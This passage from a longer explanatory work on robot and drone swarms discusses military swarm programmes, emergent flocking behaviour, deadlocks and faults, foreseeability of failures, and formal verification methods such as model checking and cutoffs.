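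Even with perfect communication, a quorum reduces mistakes only if the drones don't all make the same ones together. Suppose each drone has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a particular lorry for the radar. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about 1 in 6,800. But ten drones with the same software, looking at the same lorry from similar angles, are unlikely to err independently. If anything that misleads one drone misleads them all, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single drone.

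Setting the threshold also involves a trade-off, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more radars. Suppose the radar is there and each drone has a 70 percent chance of recognising it. If the drones vote independently, a threshold of six votes detects it about 85 percent of the time, and a threshold of eight only about 38 percent. The threshold is an example of a composition rule, the design choice that fixes how the drones' separate readings or votes combine into one group action. This choice becomes legally important when the action is an attack.

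### Perdix and its "distributed brain"

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish between command (the orders people give), control (how tasks are distributed within the swarm) and coordination (how the machines carry out those tasks together). This distinction helps in comparing military programmes. In 2020, they considered military swarms "not yet operational" and the technology "rather brittle".

In the best-known American demonstration, in October 2016, three Navy jets released 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake in California. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, operators call "plays", as a sports coach does, and the drones work out how to run them. A play might be to keep a field under surveillance. The drones cannot change the play, so operators can predict what the swarm will do, according to the fact sheet.

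The operator can predict only roughly what the swarm will do. An operator who calls a play, such as surveillance of a field, can expect to find drones over the field, but can't tell from the play's name which drone will go where or how close two of them will pass.

The Department of Defense press release on the test quotes the office's director, William Roper, who called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". Both documents attribute "collective decision-making" to the swarm, but neither names the method, describes the messages or reports what happened when messages were lost. "Collective decision-making" could refer to an auction, a quorum, or a method in which every drone solves the same problem from shared data.

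Both documents also say the swarm had no leader because every drone communicated with every other. A swarm of 103 drones has 5,253 pairs, and a technical report would need to state how many of those links worked. It is reasonable to accept that operators chose the task and that the drones adjusted to one another in some way. The only evidence for anything more specific about what the drones decided on board is the Pentagon's own statements.

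Roper also stressed that humans would always be "in the loop" in the Pentagon's future battle network. The release does not say which of the drones' choices a person would have to approve.

### OFFSET's commander and dispatcher

Engineers have published far more about OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2017. Its final field experiment was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Tennessee–Kentucky border. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, together brought more than 300 air and ground robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

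In Raytheon's system, one person in a virtual-reality headset, the swarm commander, started a plan the team had written beforehand or gave new commands, such as to surveil a certain building. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how a central program called the dispatcher then passed the command to particular vehicles. If the commander had not named any, the dispatcher picked the nearest free ones with the right equipment. For a building, that meant four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each vehicle then planned its own route on its own computer.

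A person chose the task or approved a plan that contained it, a central program usually chose the vehicles, and the vehicles chose their routes. The drones did not bid for buildings. If a drone had gone to the wrong building, investigators could have begun with the command and the dispatcher's choice. For a collision between two drones on the way, they would have had to examine how both planned their routes and what position data each had received.

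Raytheon's vehicles communicated through a base station, as mobile phones do, and buildings or trees often blocked the signal. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who write about Northrop's rival system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, point out that two neighbouring Raytheon vehicles could not exchange data unless both were connected to the base station, which increased the risk of collision. Northrop instead used a mesh network, in which vehicles can contact each other directly. With Northrop's system, one user commanded 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

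A single program can hand out every task over a mesh network, so a decentralised network does not guarantee decentralised decisions. Taranta and colleagues use the word "swarm" throughout but write that their system is "more accurately" a multi-robot system.

### What one person could supervise

The strongest claim from OFFSET is that one person can run a very large group of robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!". They monitored Raytheon's two swarm commanders during the final experiment and used an algorithm to estimate each commander's workload. The algorithm classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, and the commanders completed their missions.

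The experiment made identifying people and objects much easier than it would be in combat. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and valuable targets. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up its number in a table to find what it represented. A robot could misread or miss a tag, but it never had to distinguish a person carrying a rifle from one carrying a shovel. The workload figures are therefore good evidence that one person can direct the movements of a hundred robots, but hardly any evidence that the same person could check what the robots identify.

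Judging by Northrop's own figures, checking the swarm's results would be difficult. According to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, the company said its swarm detected about 600 tags and other scenario items in roughly 20 minutes. That is about one every two seconds, too fast for one person to examine each with any care. An officer in that position might be responsible for launching the search, but could not honestly claim to have confirmed every result.

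The headline numbers also need careful reading. According to Brown and Adams, Raytheon's team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but had a fleet of 183. C4ISRNET reports that the team's single operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. DARPA's programme manager, Timothy Chung, said afterwards that such capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* was more cautious, saying that the result's value for war depended on whether anyone could repeat it outside a controlled test.

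### Formations, front lines and a new command

Five years later, in November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that much larger aircraft had flown together. These were collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI's Hivemind software enabled them to fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft too far away to see.

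A formation is weak evidence about who decides what. Aircraft can hold the same formation by following a leader, a plan from the ground or local rules. Telling these apart requires knowing what each aircraft does when it loses contact with the others. Whether a person or the software assigns the targets matters even more for responsibility. Software could let every aircraft adjust its own position without letting any of them choose what to attack.

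Reports from the war in Ukraine use the word "swarm" loosely too. Vincent (2026) writes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that drone swarms have been "playing out" in Ukraine and the Middle East, but does not describe how the drones coordinated. The drones did not make the main decisions as a group in Operation Spider's Web, where each had its own pilot, or in the leader-and-follower strikes that Oktenli describes.

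Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military organisation, on 30 September 2026. Its target date is 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress to set it up. The command is no evidence that American swarms have become more decentralised, but it could affect who knows what about them. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment together in quick cycles. The people who set a swarm's bidding formula or voting threshold might then work closely with the people who launch it. It would be hard for either group to claim it didn't know what the other had changed, but quick changes would leave them less time to test each version.

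## Why does a swarm do things that no drone's rule describes?

Changing one number in a local rule, or adding drones without changing the rule, can turn an orderly flock into a loose cloud. This can happen even when every drone follows its rule exactly, because the rule describes how one drone reacts to its neighbours, and the change appears only when many drones react to one another at once.

### From a loose swarm to an aligned school

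Verdoucq and colleagues produced such a change with real drones in their Bordeaux flights. Besides the alignment gain, their rule had an attraction gain, which set how strongly a drone turned towards its two most influential neighbours, or away from them if they were closer than about 6.5 metres.

To measure how far the headings agreed, the team used a number called polarisation:

polarisation = the length of (**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**ₙ) ÷ *n*

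Here *n* is the number of drones and each **e** is an arrow of length 1 that points the way one drone is flying. If ten drones fly north, the arrows add up to a length of 10 and the polarisation is 1. If five fly north and five fly south, the arrows cancel and the polarisation is 0. If five fly north and five fly east, it is about 0.71. Ten drones with random headings have an average polarisation of about 0.28, because random arrows rarely cancel completely.

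The team kept the attraction gain at 0.5 and raised the alignment gain by a small step each minute. At low values the drones stayed in a loose group but pointed in different directions, which Verdoucq and colleagues call swarming. At high values they flew as an aligned "school". Polarisation fluctuated most in a narrow range between the two, called the critical region.

In the critical region, small disturbances have large effects. The alignment gain is just strong enough for the drones to agree on a heading, so a gust or a position error can undo the agreement, and one drone's turn can spread through the group. The team tested this by flying another drone at the middle of the swarm. With the gain just above the critical region, the whole group turned when the intruder approached from the front, and its alignment dropped sharply. The drones lined up again within five or six seconds. At the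 highest gains, they avoided the intruder and stayed aligned.

A designer might choose the critical region on purpose. In simulation, swarms there opened up to let an intruder through and recovered faster than aligned swarms. Verdoucq and colleagues warn that the same sensitivity makes the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors. A maker who chose this setting for its quick reactions could hardly claim to be surprised if the swarm also reacted strongly to a faulty sensor.

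The swarm also loses order more slowly than it forms it. When the team switched the gain between 0.075 and 0.4, order formed in about 5 seconds and dissolved in about 15. Verdoucq and colleagues suggest that a high gain forces the drones into line, whereas at a low gain nothing forces them apart and small disturbances have to add up. An operator who lowered the gain to make the drones spread out and search would therefore have to wait for the effect.

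### What the simulation got wrong

The simulation predicted the same kind of transition, but at lower alignment gains. Its critical region ran from 0.05 to 0.075, and alignment reached its maximum by 0.1. In flight, the critical region ran from 0.1 to 0.2. A developer who relied on the simulation and set the gain to 0.1 would have expected a steady flock, but the real flock would have been close to disorder.

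Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone responds to commands. The real flights also had wind, transmission errors and delays that the simulation left out. Some of the delay probably came from the ground station, which relayed the drones' positions and commands. The same rule running on the drones' own computers might have a different critical region, so the figures from Bordeaux cannot be assumed to hold for another system. The flight data are also limited, because the team flew each scenario only a few times, and one value, at a gain of 0.175, does not fit the trend.

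### Why twenty drones did not fly like ten

Verdoucq and colleagues also simulated twenty drones. The larger group needed about twice the alignment gain to reach the same polarisation, and at low gains it spread out much more. They don't explain why in detail, but a likely reason is that each drone still reacted to only two neighbours, so agreement had to pass through more drones, with more chances for error.

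This could account for the invented helicopter case. If the fire service's drones behaved like the simulated ones and had an alignment gain of 0.1, ten of them would hold a common heading. With twenty drones, the critical region would move up to roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the same gain would be at its lower edge. The twenty might fly in good order for a few minutes until a gust or the hot air above the fire disturbed them. They would then spread out, and the outermost drones would leave the search area because the rule sets no hard boundary.

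Nothing in the rule mentions the number of drones, so the logs showed no drone breaking it.

Doubling the gain might have kept the twenty drones together, but Verdoucq and colleagues found that very high gains push the commands to their limits and can make the drones oscillate. Nobody flew twenty drones in this study, and the simulation had already misplaced the transition for ten, so the maker could not have relied on it to find the right gain for twenty. The maker could still have learned from the simulation that the number of drones mattered and that twenty needed their own flight test.

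### More drones, more close encounters

The number of drones can matter even when each has just as much room. Balázs and colleagues simulated their traffic algorithm with 100 drones and then with 5,000 at the same density. The drones progressed towards their destinations at almost exactly the same speed in both simulations. But the larger one had about 270 times as many "collisions" (pairs that came closer than a set distance), or about 5.4 times as many per drone.

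The collision risk per pair nevertheless fell to roughly a tenth, because 5,000 drones form about 2,500 times as many pairs as 100 do, and most of those pairs are drones on opposite sides of the arena that never meet. The total number of collisions matters more to someone standing underneath. If 100 drones had 6 close encounters in ten minutes, 5,000 would have about 1,600, whereas an increase in proportion to the number of drones would give 300.

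In other systems, problems appear suddenly. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, simulated warehouse robots, robots that push objects together and robots that move as a group towards a light. In all three, adding robots improved performance up to a point. Beyond that point, some runs of an identical set-up worked almost perfectly and others jammed. In the warehouse, some runs at the same arrival rate delivered the maximum number of robots to their destinations and others delivered almost none.

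A swarm's average score can hide the fact that it works in some runs and fails in others. If half the runs score 100 and half score 0, the average is 50, even though no run scored 50. A maker who reported only the average would make the swarm look consistently mediocre.

Kuckling and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the jam, in which adding one robot can tip a working group into near-total blockage. Removing that robot may not clear the jam, and the operator may have to remove many more. Close to the tipping point, the simulated group can also work well for a long time before it jams. The Bordeaux drones could fly for only 15 to 20 minutes per battery. A test that short could end before a delayed jam began, and the first person to see one would be an operator who kept a swarm going for hours by swapping drones.

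Kuckling and colleagues present their evidence as suggestive. It comes from simulations and models, and they hope future work will show whether real industrial systems behave this way.

### When every drone gives way

A group can also stop because all its members are being careful. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied robots whose software changes each robot's intended velocity as little as possible while keeping a minimum distance from the others. Suppose two such robots meet head-on and each has its destination behind the other:

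1. Each robot's intended velocity points straight at the other robot.
2. When they reach the minimum distance, any movement forward would break the limit.
3. A sideways movement is allowed, but it is no closer to the intended velocity than standing still, and it adds a movement that the robot did not intend. The smallest permitted change is therefore to stop.
4. Both robots stop, and since nothing has changed a moment later, both stay stopped.

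This is a deadlock. The software treats safety as a strict requirement and progress as a preference, so it gives up progress first. Grover and colleagues proved that the two robots get stuck even if one is set to head for its goal much more aggressively than the other. They also proved that three robots deadlock in certain symmetric arrangements. When they ran the software on three small wheeled robots, all three stopped short of their goals until a person intervened. The number of possible arrangements in which robots get stuck grows very quickly with the number of robots.

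A group of robots can also keep adjusting their movements without making progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) call this livelock in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*. For drones, either problem uses up the battery. A multicopter can hover only briefly while it waits, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

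Blocked movement can also stop a decision. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), a drone must fly to a voting position before it can help confirm a find. In crowded conditions, the repulsion that keeps drones apart sometimes trapped a working drone on its way there, and the group kept waiting because the vote had no time limit. The system adjusted the number of votes required when a drone crashed, but it had no way to deal with a working drone that could not arrive.

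Tests can easily miss these problems. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) reports occasional deadlocks in its simulations and notes that symmetry encourages them. In one example, the researchers randomised the starting positions for that reason. This makes sense for studying collision avoidance, but a safety tester should include the symmetric cases, because they occur often enough in real missions, for example when two drones patrol the same street in opposite directions.

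In one remedy, from Sinhmar and colleagues, each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed. A robot that would reach a crossing slightly earlier speeds up, and one that would reach it later slows down. Each adjustment widens the gap between their arrival times, so a small disturbance is enough to break a tie. They proved that this prevents both collisions and deadlock if the robots can sense far enough and respond fast enough, among other conditions. Robots that meet head-on still need a new path. Because the problem and some solutions have been published, a maker could not plausibly claim that nobody knew careful drones could block each other.

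### A half-broken robot can be worse than a dead one

People often call swarms robust because the group can lose a member and carry on. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines that claim for a swarm of ground robots that use radio to stay together. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence and turns back when it starts to lose contact with the others.

One study of a robot swarm listed six kinds of fault and worked out how each would affect five things the swarm could do, such as staying together or moving to a target. Half of the 30 combinations had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six had serious ones. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer move but still took part in the radio network. Its neighbours kept receiving its signal, so they turned back whenever they were about to leave it behind, and one stuck robot could hold the whole group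 in place. A robot that had lost all power did much less harm, because it sent no signal and the others drove around it.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield later measured the effect with ten small robots that used infrared signals to stay together. They switched off a robot completely, or only its motors, and timed how long the rest of the swarm took to get away from it.

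| Fault | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached its goal in only 6 of 10 runs |

Adding more robots does not solve the problem. A bigger swarm has more members that can fail, and in this design it also moves more slowly and must travel further to get clear of a failed one. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that a swarm of 40 would have only an even chance of working properly if each robot failed on average once every eight hours. The exact figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates from tests with ten robots, but it rests on a stronger argument that beyond some size, robots fail faster than the group can leave them behind.

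The harm a fault does also depends on the surroundings. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that robots with failing motors had little or no effect on the others in open space, but delayed them in confined spaces or where robots depended on one another to keep a link to a fixed point. Some failures helped, because a robot that broke down before reaching a narrow corridor reduced the traffic inside.

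All of these were ground robots. A drone whose motors stop falls, so the closest equivalent in the air would be one that hovers in place because of a navigation fault and keeps broadcasting. It could hold back a flock whose rule draws drones towards their neighbours, but a pure traffic rule would mostly send the others around it. Either way, switching a drone off completely is a poor test of how a half-working one would affect the flock.

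### Why approving one drone does not approve the group

An inspector could confirm that the motors, radio and software in each of the fire service's twenty drones worked as designed and still not know whether the twenty would stay together. That depends on how many drones fly, how closely, with what settings and in what conditions, none of which is a property of one aircraft.

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers have to look for design errors in both the individual robot and the swarm. In their view, because the swarm's behaviour is emergent, a design error at that level can only be an error in the specification, the document that states what the swarm should do. In the helicopter case, the specification presumably didn't cover how many drones could fly or how far they could spread. A person wrote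 that document and other people approved it, so the omission can be traced to them even though nobody scripted the swarm's movements.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a gap between engineers of single aircraft, who rely on predictable designs and spare hardware, and swarm researchers, who rely on the resilience of the group. Each group could assume that the other's methods had covered the problem.

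Checking individual drones is still necessary, because better drones make a better swarm. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a swarm of 70 robots that ran for 24 hours between failures was as reliable as a swarm of 20 that ran for 8. But the quality of the individual drones is not enough to determine how large a swarm can safely be.

### What could someone have foreseen?

It helps to separate three grades of foreseeability:

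- **Foreseen:** someone responsible for the swarm knew that it could behave this way.
- **Foreseeable but untested:** nobody knew, but a competent person in that role had good reason to check and did not.
- **Not reasonably foreseeable:** a competent person would have had no good reason to suspect it, even after proper checks.

If the developers of the 2018 flocking rule had flown their drones with the crash-prone settings their search favoured, any resulting collision would have belonged in the first grade.

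The helicopter case fits the second grade, at least for the maker. The maker had tested ten drones but sold a system that would accept twenty, and published work had shown that group size can change how a swarm behaves. If one of its engineers had simulated twenty drones, seen them scatter and said nothing, the case would move up to the first grade. For the operator, it may belong in the third. A fire officer cannot be expected to read papers on flocking, and if the manual gave no limit, the officer had no reason to think that more drones would behave differently.

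The third grade needs a more unusual example. Suppose the maker had flown twenty drones many times, in wind, near fires and with half-broken drones among them, and the group then scattered because a new batch of positioning chips had a hidden defect that none of the normal checks had revealed. The maker would have had little reason to look for such a defect, but the chips' supplier might have known about it, so the failure could still be foreseeable to someone.

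The grade also depends on how precisely one describes the event. Developers could have predicted that a larger group might lose its common heading and leave the search area, and they could have tested for it, even though nobody could have predicted that a particular drone would cross a particular helicopter's path. The useful description is the one from which a careful person would have known what to check. How much legal weight foreseeability carries is a separate question.

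Listing every hazard in advance is difficult. Winfield and Nembrini point out that there is no formal method for identifying hazards, so engineers instead brainstorm and write down all they can think of, however unlikely. A hazard's absence from the list therefore shows only that nobody on the team thought of it. Any such list should by now include large groups, blocked drones and drones that have partly failed.

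Much swarm behaviour probably falls into the second grade, because few people have tested swarms outdoors. Phillips, Tran and Bradley surveyed 330 recent research papers that proposed new swarm methods (*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, 2026). Only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 percent tested more than three drones. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) warns that coordination methods which work in simulation may produce oscillations or deadlocks in real fleets. The lack of evidence may excuse a maker for wrongly predicting what twenty drones would do, but it is a poor excuse for not testing them, because the maker could easily have found out that the evidence was lacking.

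## Can a swarm's behaviour be proved in advance?

A mathematical proof can cover every possible run of a model of a swarm, including runs that no tester thought of, whereas a test covers only the runs that someone flew or simulated. People have written some of these proofs by hand, including one that the bundle auction reaches at least half of the best possible total. A computer can do much of the proving if engineers first give it a precise requirement and a model simple enough to search completely.

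### Writing the requirement down

A computer can't check a requirement as vague as "the swarm should stay together", so engineers write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its most useful symbols are G ("always from now on") and F ("at some point from now on"). In the table, *n* is the number of drones and one step of the model lasts one second.

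| Requirement | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Drone 1 is always connected to the group | G connected₁ |
| Drone 1 may lose contact but always regains it | G F connected₁ |
| At least 90 percent of the drones arrive within ten minutes | F≤600 (number arrived ≥ 0.9 × *n*) |
| Drone 1 has at least a 90 percent chance of being connected within ten steps | P≥0.9 [F≤10 connected₁] |

Lomuscio and Pirovano use the last requirement as an example in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. Its 90 percent is a probability for one robot, whereas the 90 percent in the row above is a share of the group. If each of ten drones independently has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, at least nine will do so in only about 74 percent of missions.

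A precise formula can still have a loophole. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues apply the second requirement in the table to every robot and count a robot as connected if it has at least one neighbour. They point out that a group of four or more robots could split in two and still pass, because each robot would have a neighbour in its own half. They avoided the problem by studying only two or three robots. A maker who used the same formula for twenty drones could truthfully claim to have proved that every drone keeps regaining contact. The swarm could still break up, and the fault would then lie with whoever wrote or accepted the formula.

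### Checking every run

Model checking automatically tests whether every possible run of a mathematical model meets a stated requirement. The model lists the states each robot can be in and the ways it can move between them. A model checker combines the robots' models and searches everything the group could do. If a run breaks the requirement, the program prints it as a counterexample. An endless run of a model with a finite number of states must eventually revisit a state, so the program can show an endless failure as a loop.

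In 2012, Dixon and colleagues applied this method to the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping ground robots in radio contact:

1. A robot normally moves straight ahead.
2. If its number of neighbours falls below a threshold called alpha, it turns round and heads back.
3. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns left or right at random and carries on. Without this turn, the swarm would collapse in on itself.

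In the model, the robots were on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot could detect others in the eight squares around it, and alpha was 1. The check succeeded with two robots that moved at the same time but failed with three.

In the counterexample, two neighbouring robots head north and the third, next to them, heads south. After one step the third robot has lost contact, so it turns round. By the time it is back where it started, the others are two squares ahead. All three now move north at the same speed, so the third never catches up. A longer radio range and a higher alpha did not fix the problem.

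The failure matched a known flaw, and it also appeared when Dixon and colleagues simulated three robots. Testers who ran only a few simulations might have missed it, because it depends on which way the robots face at the start. However, a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it would happen.

The result also depended on an assumption about timing. When the robots took turns instead of moving together, even two of them failed the check, because a robot that had lost contact might have to wait before it could react. When each robot could move at its own pace, one could take hundreds of steps before the other moved at all. Dixon and colleagues judged simultaneous movement the most realistic, since the real robots behaved almost as if they moved in step. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about real robots that the computer could not check. An inspector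 who received only the successful two-robot result would need to know that the check failed under the other timing assumptions.

### Why the number of states explodes

Each robot in this model can be on any of 25 squares, face in four directions and be either moving forward or trying to rejoin the group, which gives 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 combinations. Each extra robot multiplies the maximum total by 200, so two robots have up to 40,000 combinations, three have up to 8 million and ten have up to about 10²³. A finer grid would make the multiplier larger.

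This growth is called the state explosion. In Dixon and colleagues' tests, checking two robots that moved simultaneously took less than a second. Three robots took up to an hour on the five-by-five grid and longer on a six-by-six one. Some model checkers can handle very many states by processing large sets of them together, but enough drones will produce too many states even for them. A successful check of ten drones also doesn't prove that a swarm of twenty will behave correctly.

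### Two remedies: counting and cutoffs

A small invented model shows how to avoid both problems. Several drones share one landing pad. Each drone is flying, approaching or landed, and only one changes state at a time. An approaching drone always lands, and a landed drone can take off again. Two drones must never be on the pad together.

Suppose the rule lets a flying drone begin its approach whenever the pad is empty. All the drones are interchangeable, so the model does not need to record which drone is where. It only needs three counts: the numbers flying, approaching and landed. With two drones, the following can happen:

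(2, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 2, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 2)

Both drones begin their approach while the pad is empty, and both land. This failure needs at least two drones, and it can happen in any larger group because two of the drones can make the same moves while the rest keep flying. Checking two drones therefore gives the answer for every larger group. Two is called a cutoff here, meaning a swarm size for which the answer also holds for every larger swarm.

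Suppose the designer changes the rule so that a drone begins its approach only if no other drone is approaching or landed. For a group of *n* drones, only three sets of counts can occur: (*n*, 0, 0), (*n* − 1, 1, 0) and (*n* − 1, 0, 1). None has two drones on the pad, so the new rule is safe for any number of drones. Replacing named drones with counts is a form of counter abstraction.

This proof assumes that a drone checks the pad and begins its approach in a single step. If messages arrive late, two drones could each find the approach clear and begin it.

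### Ninety robots against two

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how much time a cutoff can save. In their example, each robot moves along its own track and has a position sensor that can be wrong by one place. The robot stops when the sensor reads 3 or more, aiming to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Once it has stopped, it must "know" that every other robot is in that target area. A robot knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation the robot could not tell apart from its own.

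Ordinary model checking took 18 seconds for 30 robots, which had more than 10²⁷ possible states, and about 14 minutes for 60. For 90 robots, the program had not even finished building the model after an hour. But Kouvaros and Lomuscio had proved that for systems of this type, the cutoff equals the number of different robots that the requirement mentions at once. Here the cutoff is two, because the requirement mentions a robot that has stopped and any other robot. Checking two robots took less than 0.1 seconds and settled the question for every larger number.

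The result for two robots extends to larger swarms because the robots hardly affect one another. They advance in step, but each has its own track, so extra robots cannot block the others. Two robots can do exactly the same things whether they are alone or among a thousand others. The result does not apply to flocks, where a drone turns because its neighbours turn.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), the same researchers, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, turned to robots that do affect one another. Their method individually tracks the few robots mentioned in the requirement. For all the others, it records only which states have at least one robot in them. The landing-pad model has three states, so there are at most seven combinations for the other drones, however many there are.

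This simplification saves a lot of work but loses information. If the model records only that at least one drone is approaching, there could be one or fifty. When one lands, the model has to allow for both a clear approach and more drones on their way, so it includes some runs that no real group could produce. A requirement that holds in the simplified model holds for every larger group, but a failure may be a false alarm because it may occur only in those impossible runs.

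After such a failure, their program looks for a cutoff by trying larger and larger groups. The search may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff. For a version of the alpha algorithm, the program found a cutoff of three and showed that the connection requirement fails for every group of three or more. Without the cutoff, the program could check five robots directly but ran out of time on seven.

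Dixon and colleagues' result left open the possibility that a larger group would stay together better. The cutoff rules that out for this version, with a five-by-five grid, an alpha of 2 and no collision avoidance, so a maker who knew of the flaw could not fix it by selling customers more robots.

### How many robots are enough?

Some group behaviour appears only when the group is large enough. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* defines an emergence threshold as a swarm size at and above which a requirement always holds. Smaller swarms may or may not meet the requirement. Kouvaros and Lomuscio motivate the idea with ten flying robots that keep formation until someone adds an eleventh, which is close to what happened to the fire service's flock in the helicopter case.

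Unlike the search for a cutoff, their method always finishes, provided that the robots move in step on a finite grid. It calculates a group size at and above which the answer stays the same, and a model checker then finds the answer at that size. If the answer is yes, that size is an emergence threshold. If it is no, every group of that size or larger can fail, which might be just as useful to a maker deciding how many drones to allow.

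The researchers applied the method to the beta algorithm, a relative of the alpha algorithm in which robots also consider whether their neighbours can still detect a robot they have lost. The calculated size was 16, and they found that groups of 16 or more do not reliably gather into one permanent cluster. The example illustrates the method better than it tests the algorithm, because the algorithm as described has a robot turn back when a certain count is below a threshold of zero, which means the robots would never turn back.

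Many rules also involve chance. Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the idea to such rules in 2018 and tested it on an ant coverage algorithm, in which robots have to visit every square of a grid. Each square stores how many times it has been visited. A robot moves to the least-visited neighbouring square and chooses at random in a tie.

The method works because, in a very large swarm, every action the rule allows is almost certain to be taken by at least one robot. It first assumes that every allowed action happens at each step and checks whether the swarm meets the requirement. It then calculates how many robots would make that assumption likely enough to hold.

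On a three-by-three grid, 16 robots are enough for a 25 percent chance of visiting every square by the deadline, and 51 are enough for a 99 percent chance. On a five-by-five grid, the figures are 70 and 183. On a ten-by-ten grid, the program showed that a threshold exists but ran out of time before finding it.

The threshold of fifty-one robots for nine squares is high partly because of the tight deadline. Robots on this grid, the smallest, had only two moves, the minimum needed to get from the starting corner to the farthest square. Lomuscio and Pirovano also point out that their thresholds are sufficient but may not be the smallest that would work.

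A more serious problem for drones is that the model's robots all start in the same square and can share squares without getting in each other's way, so adding robots cannot cause a jam. Kuckling and colleagues' simulated warehouse robots did jam when there were too many, so an operator cannot assume from "51 or more" that 500 drones would work.

### When more robots make failure likelier

In other models, adding robots does harm. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, a 2022 preprint by Lomuscio and Pirovano, describes robots that move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be wrong by up to two positions in either direction, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when the sensor reads 20 or more, then signal the robots without sensors to stop too.

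At position 18, one place too early, a robot with a sensor has a 20 percent chance of reading 20 and stopping. If seven robots have sensors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one stops early is about 79 percent. One mistaken robot is enough to stop all the robots without sensors. Using their program, Lomuscio and Pirovano confirmed that the worst-case probability of a stop outside the target area rises with the number of sensors. For groups of any size, the program gave a limit of 100 percent.

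The composition rule causes this problem because it lets a single robot's reading determine what the whole swarm does. A designer could have found the flaw with pencil and paper, but it would be much harder to spot in a rule with dozens of states.

The same program can give limits on the chance of failure that an operator could use. In another example, a group has to send messages over four radio channels while an opponent tries to jam them. The receiver accepts at most one message per round. An attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time on a clear channel and 30 percent on a jammed one. For six messages, the worst-case probability that some have not got through is about 19 percent after 25 rounds and 0.3 percent after 45, for any number of transmitters and jammers.

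The first of these figures is also the chance of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, so the worst case is evidently one attempt per round, always on a jammed channel. The result is only as reliable as the 80 and 30 percent figures, which Lomuscio and Pirovano chose for the example. A maker would have to measure the corresponding figures for its own radios.

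### Questions that no program can always answer

Their program sometimes returns no answer, and more computing power would not completely solve this. Checking a requirement for every possible group size is undecidable in general, meaning no program can give the right answer in all cases.

In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) found that whether a safety question has this problem can depend on timing. Their robots occupy positions on a ring and have no memory or means of communication. Each robot can see where the others are, and then stays put or moves one place. The number of robots is fixed, but the ring can be any size. The question is whether the group can ever reach a forbidden arrangement, such as two robots in the same place.

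If robots look and move in one step, a program can always answer this question, whether all of them do so together or only some at a time. If a robot can look, wait and then move on the basis of an outdated view, the question becomes undecidable. The proof works as follows:

1. Sangnier and colleagues construct a rule that makes 42 robots imitate a simple computer. The distances between certain robots store the numbers in its memory.
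2. One robot decides to move when the computer starts, but delays its move.
3. Another robot moves only if the computer finishes its calculation. The first robot then completes its old move, and the two collide.
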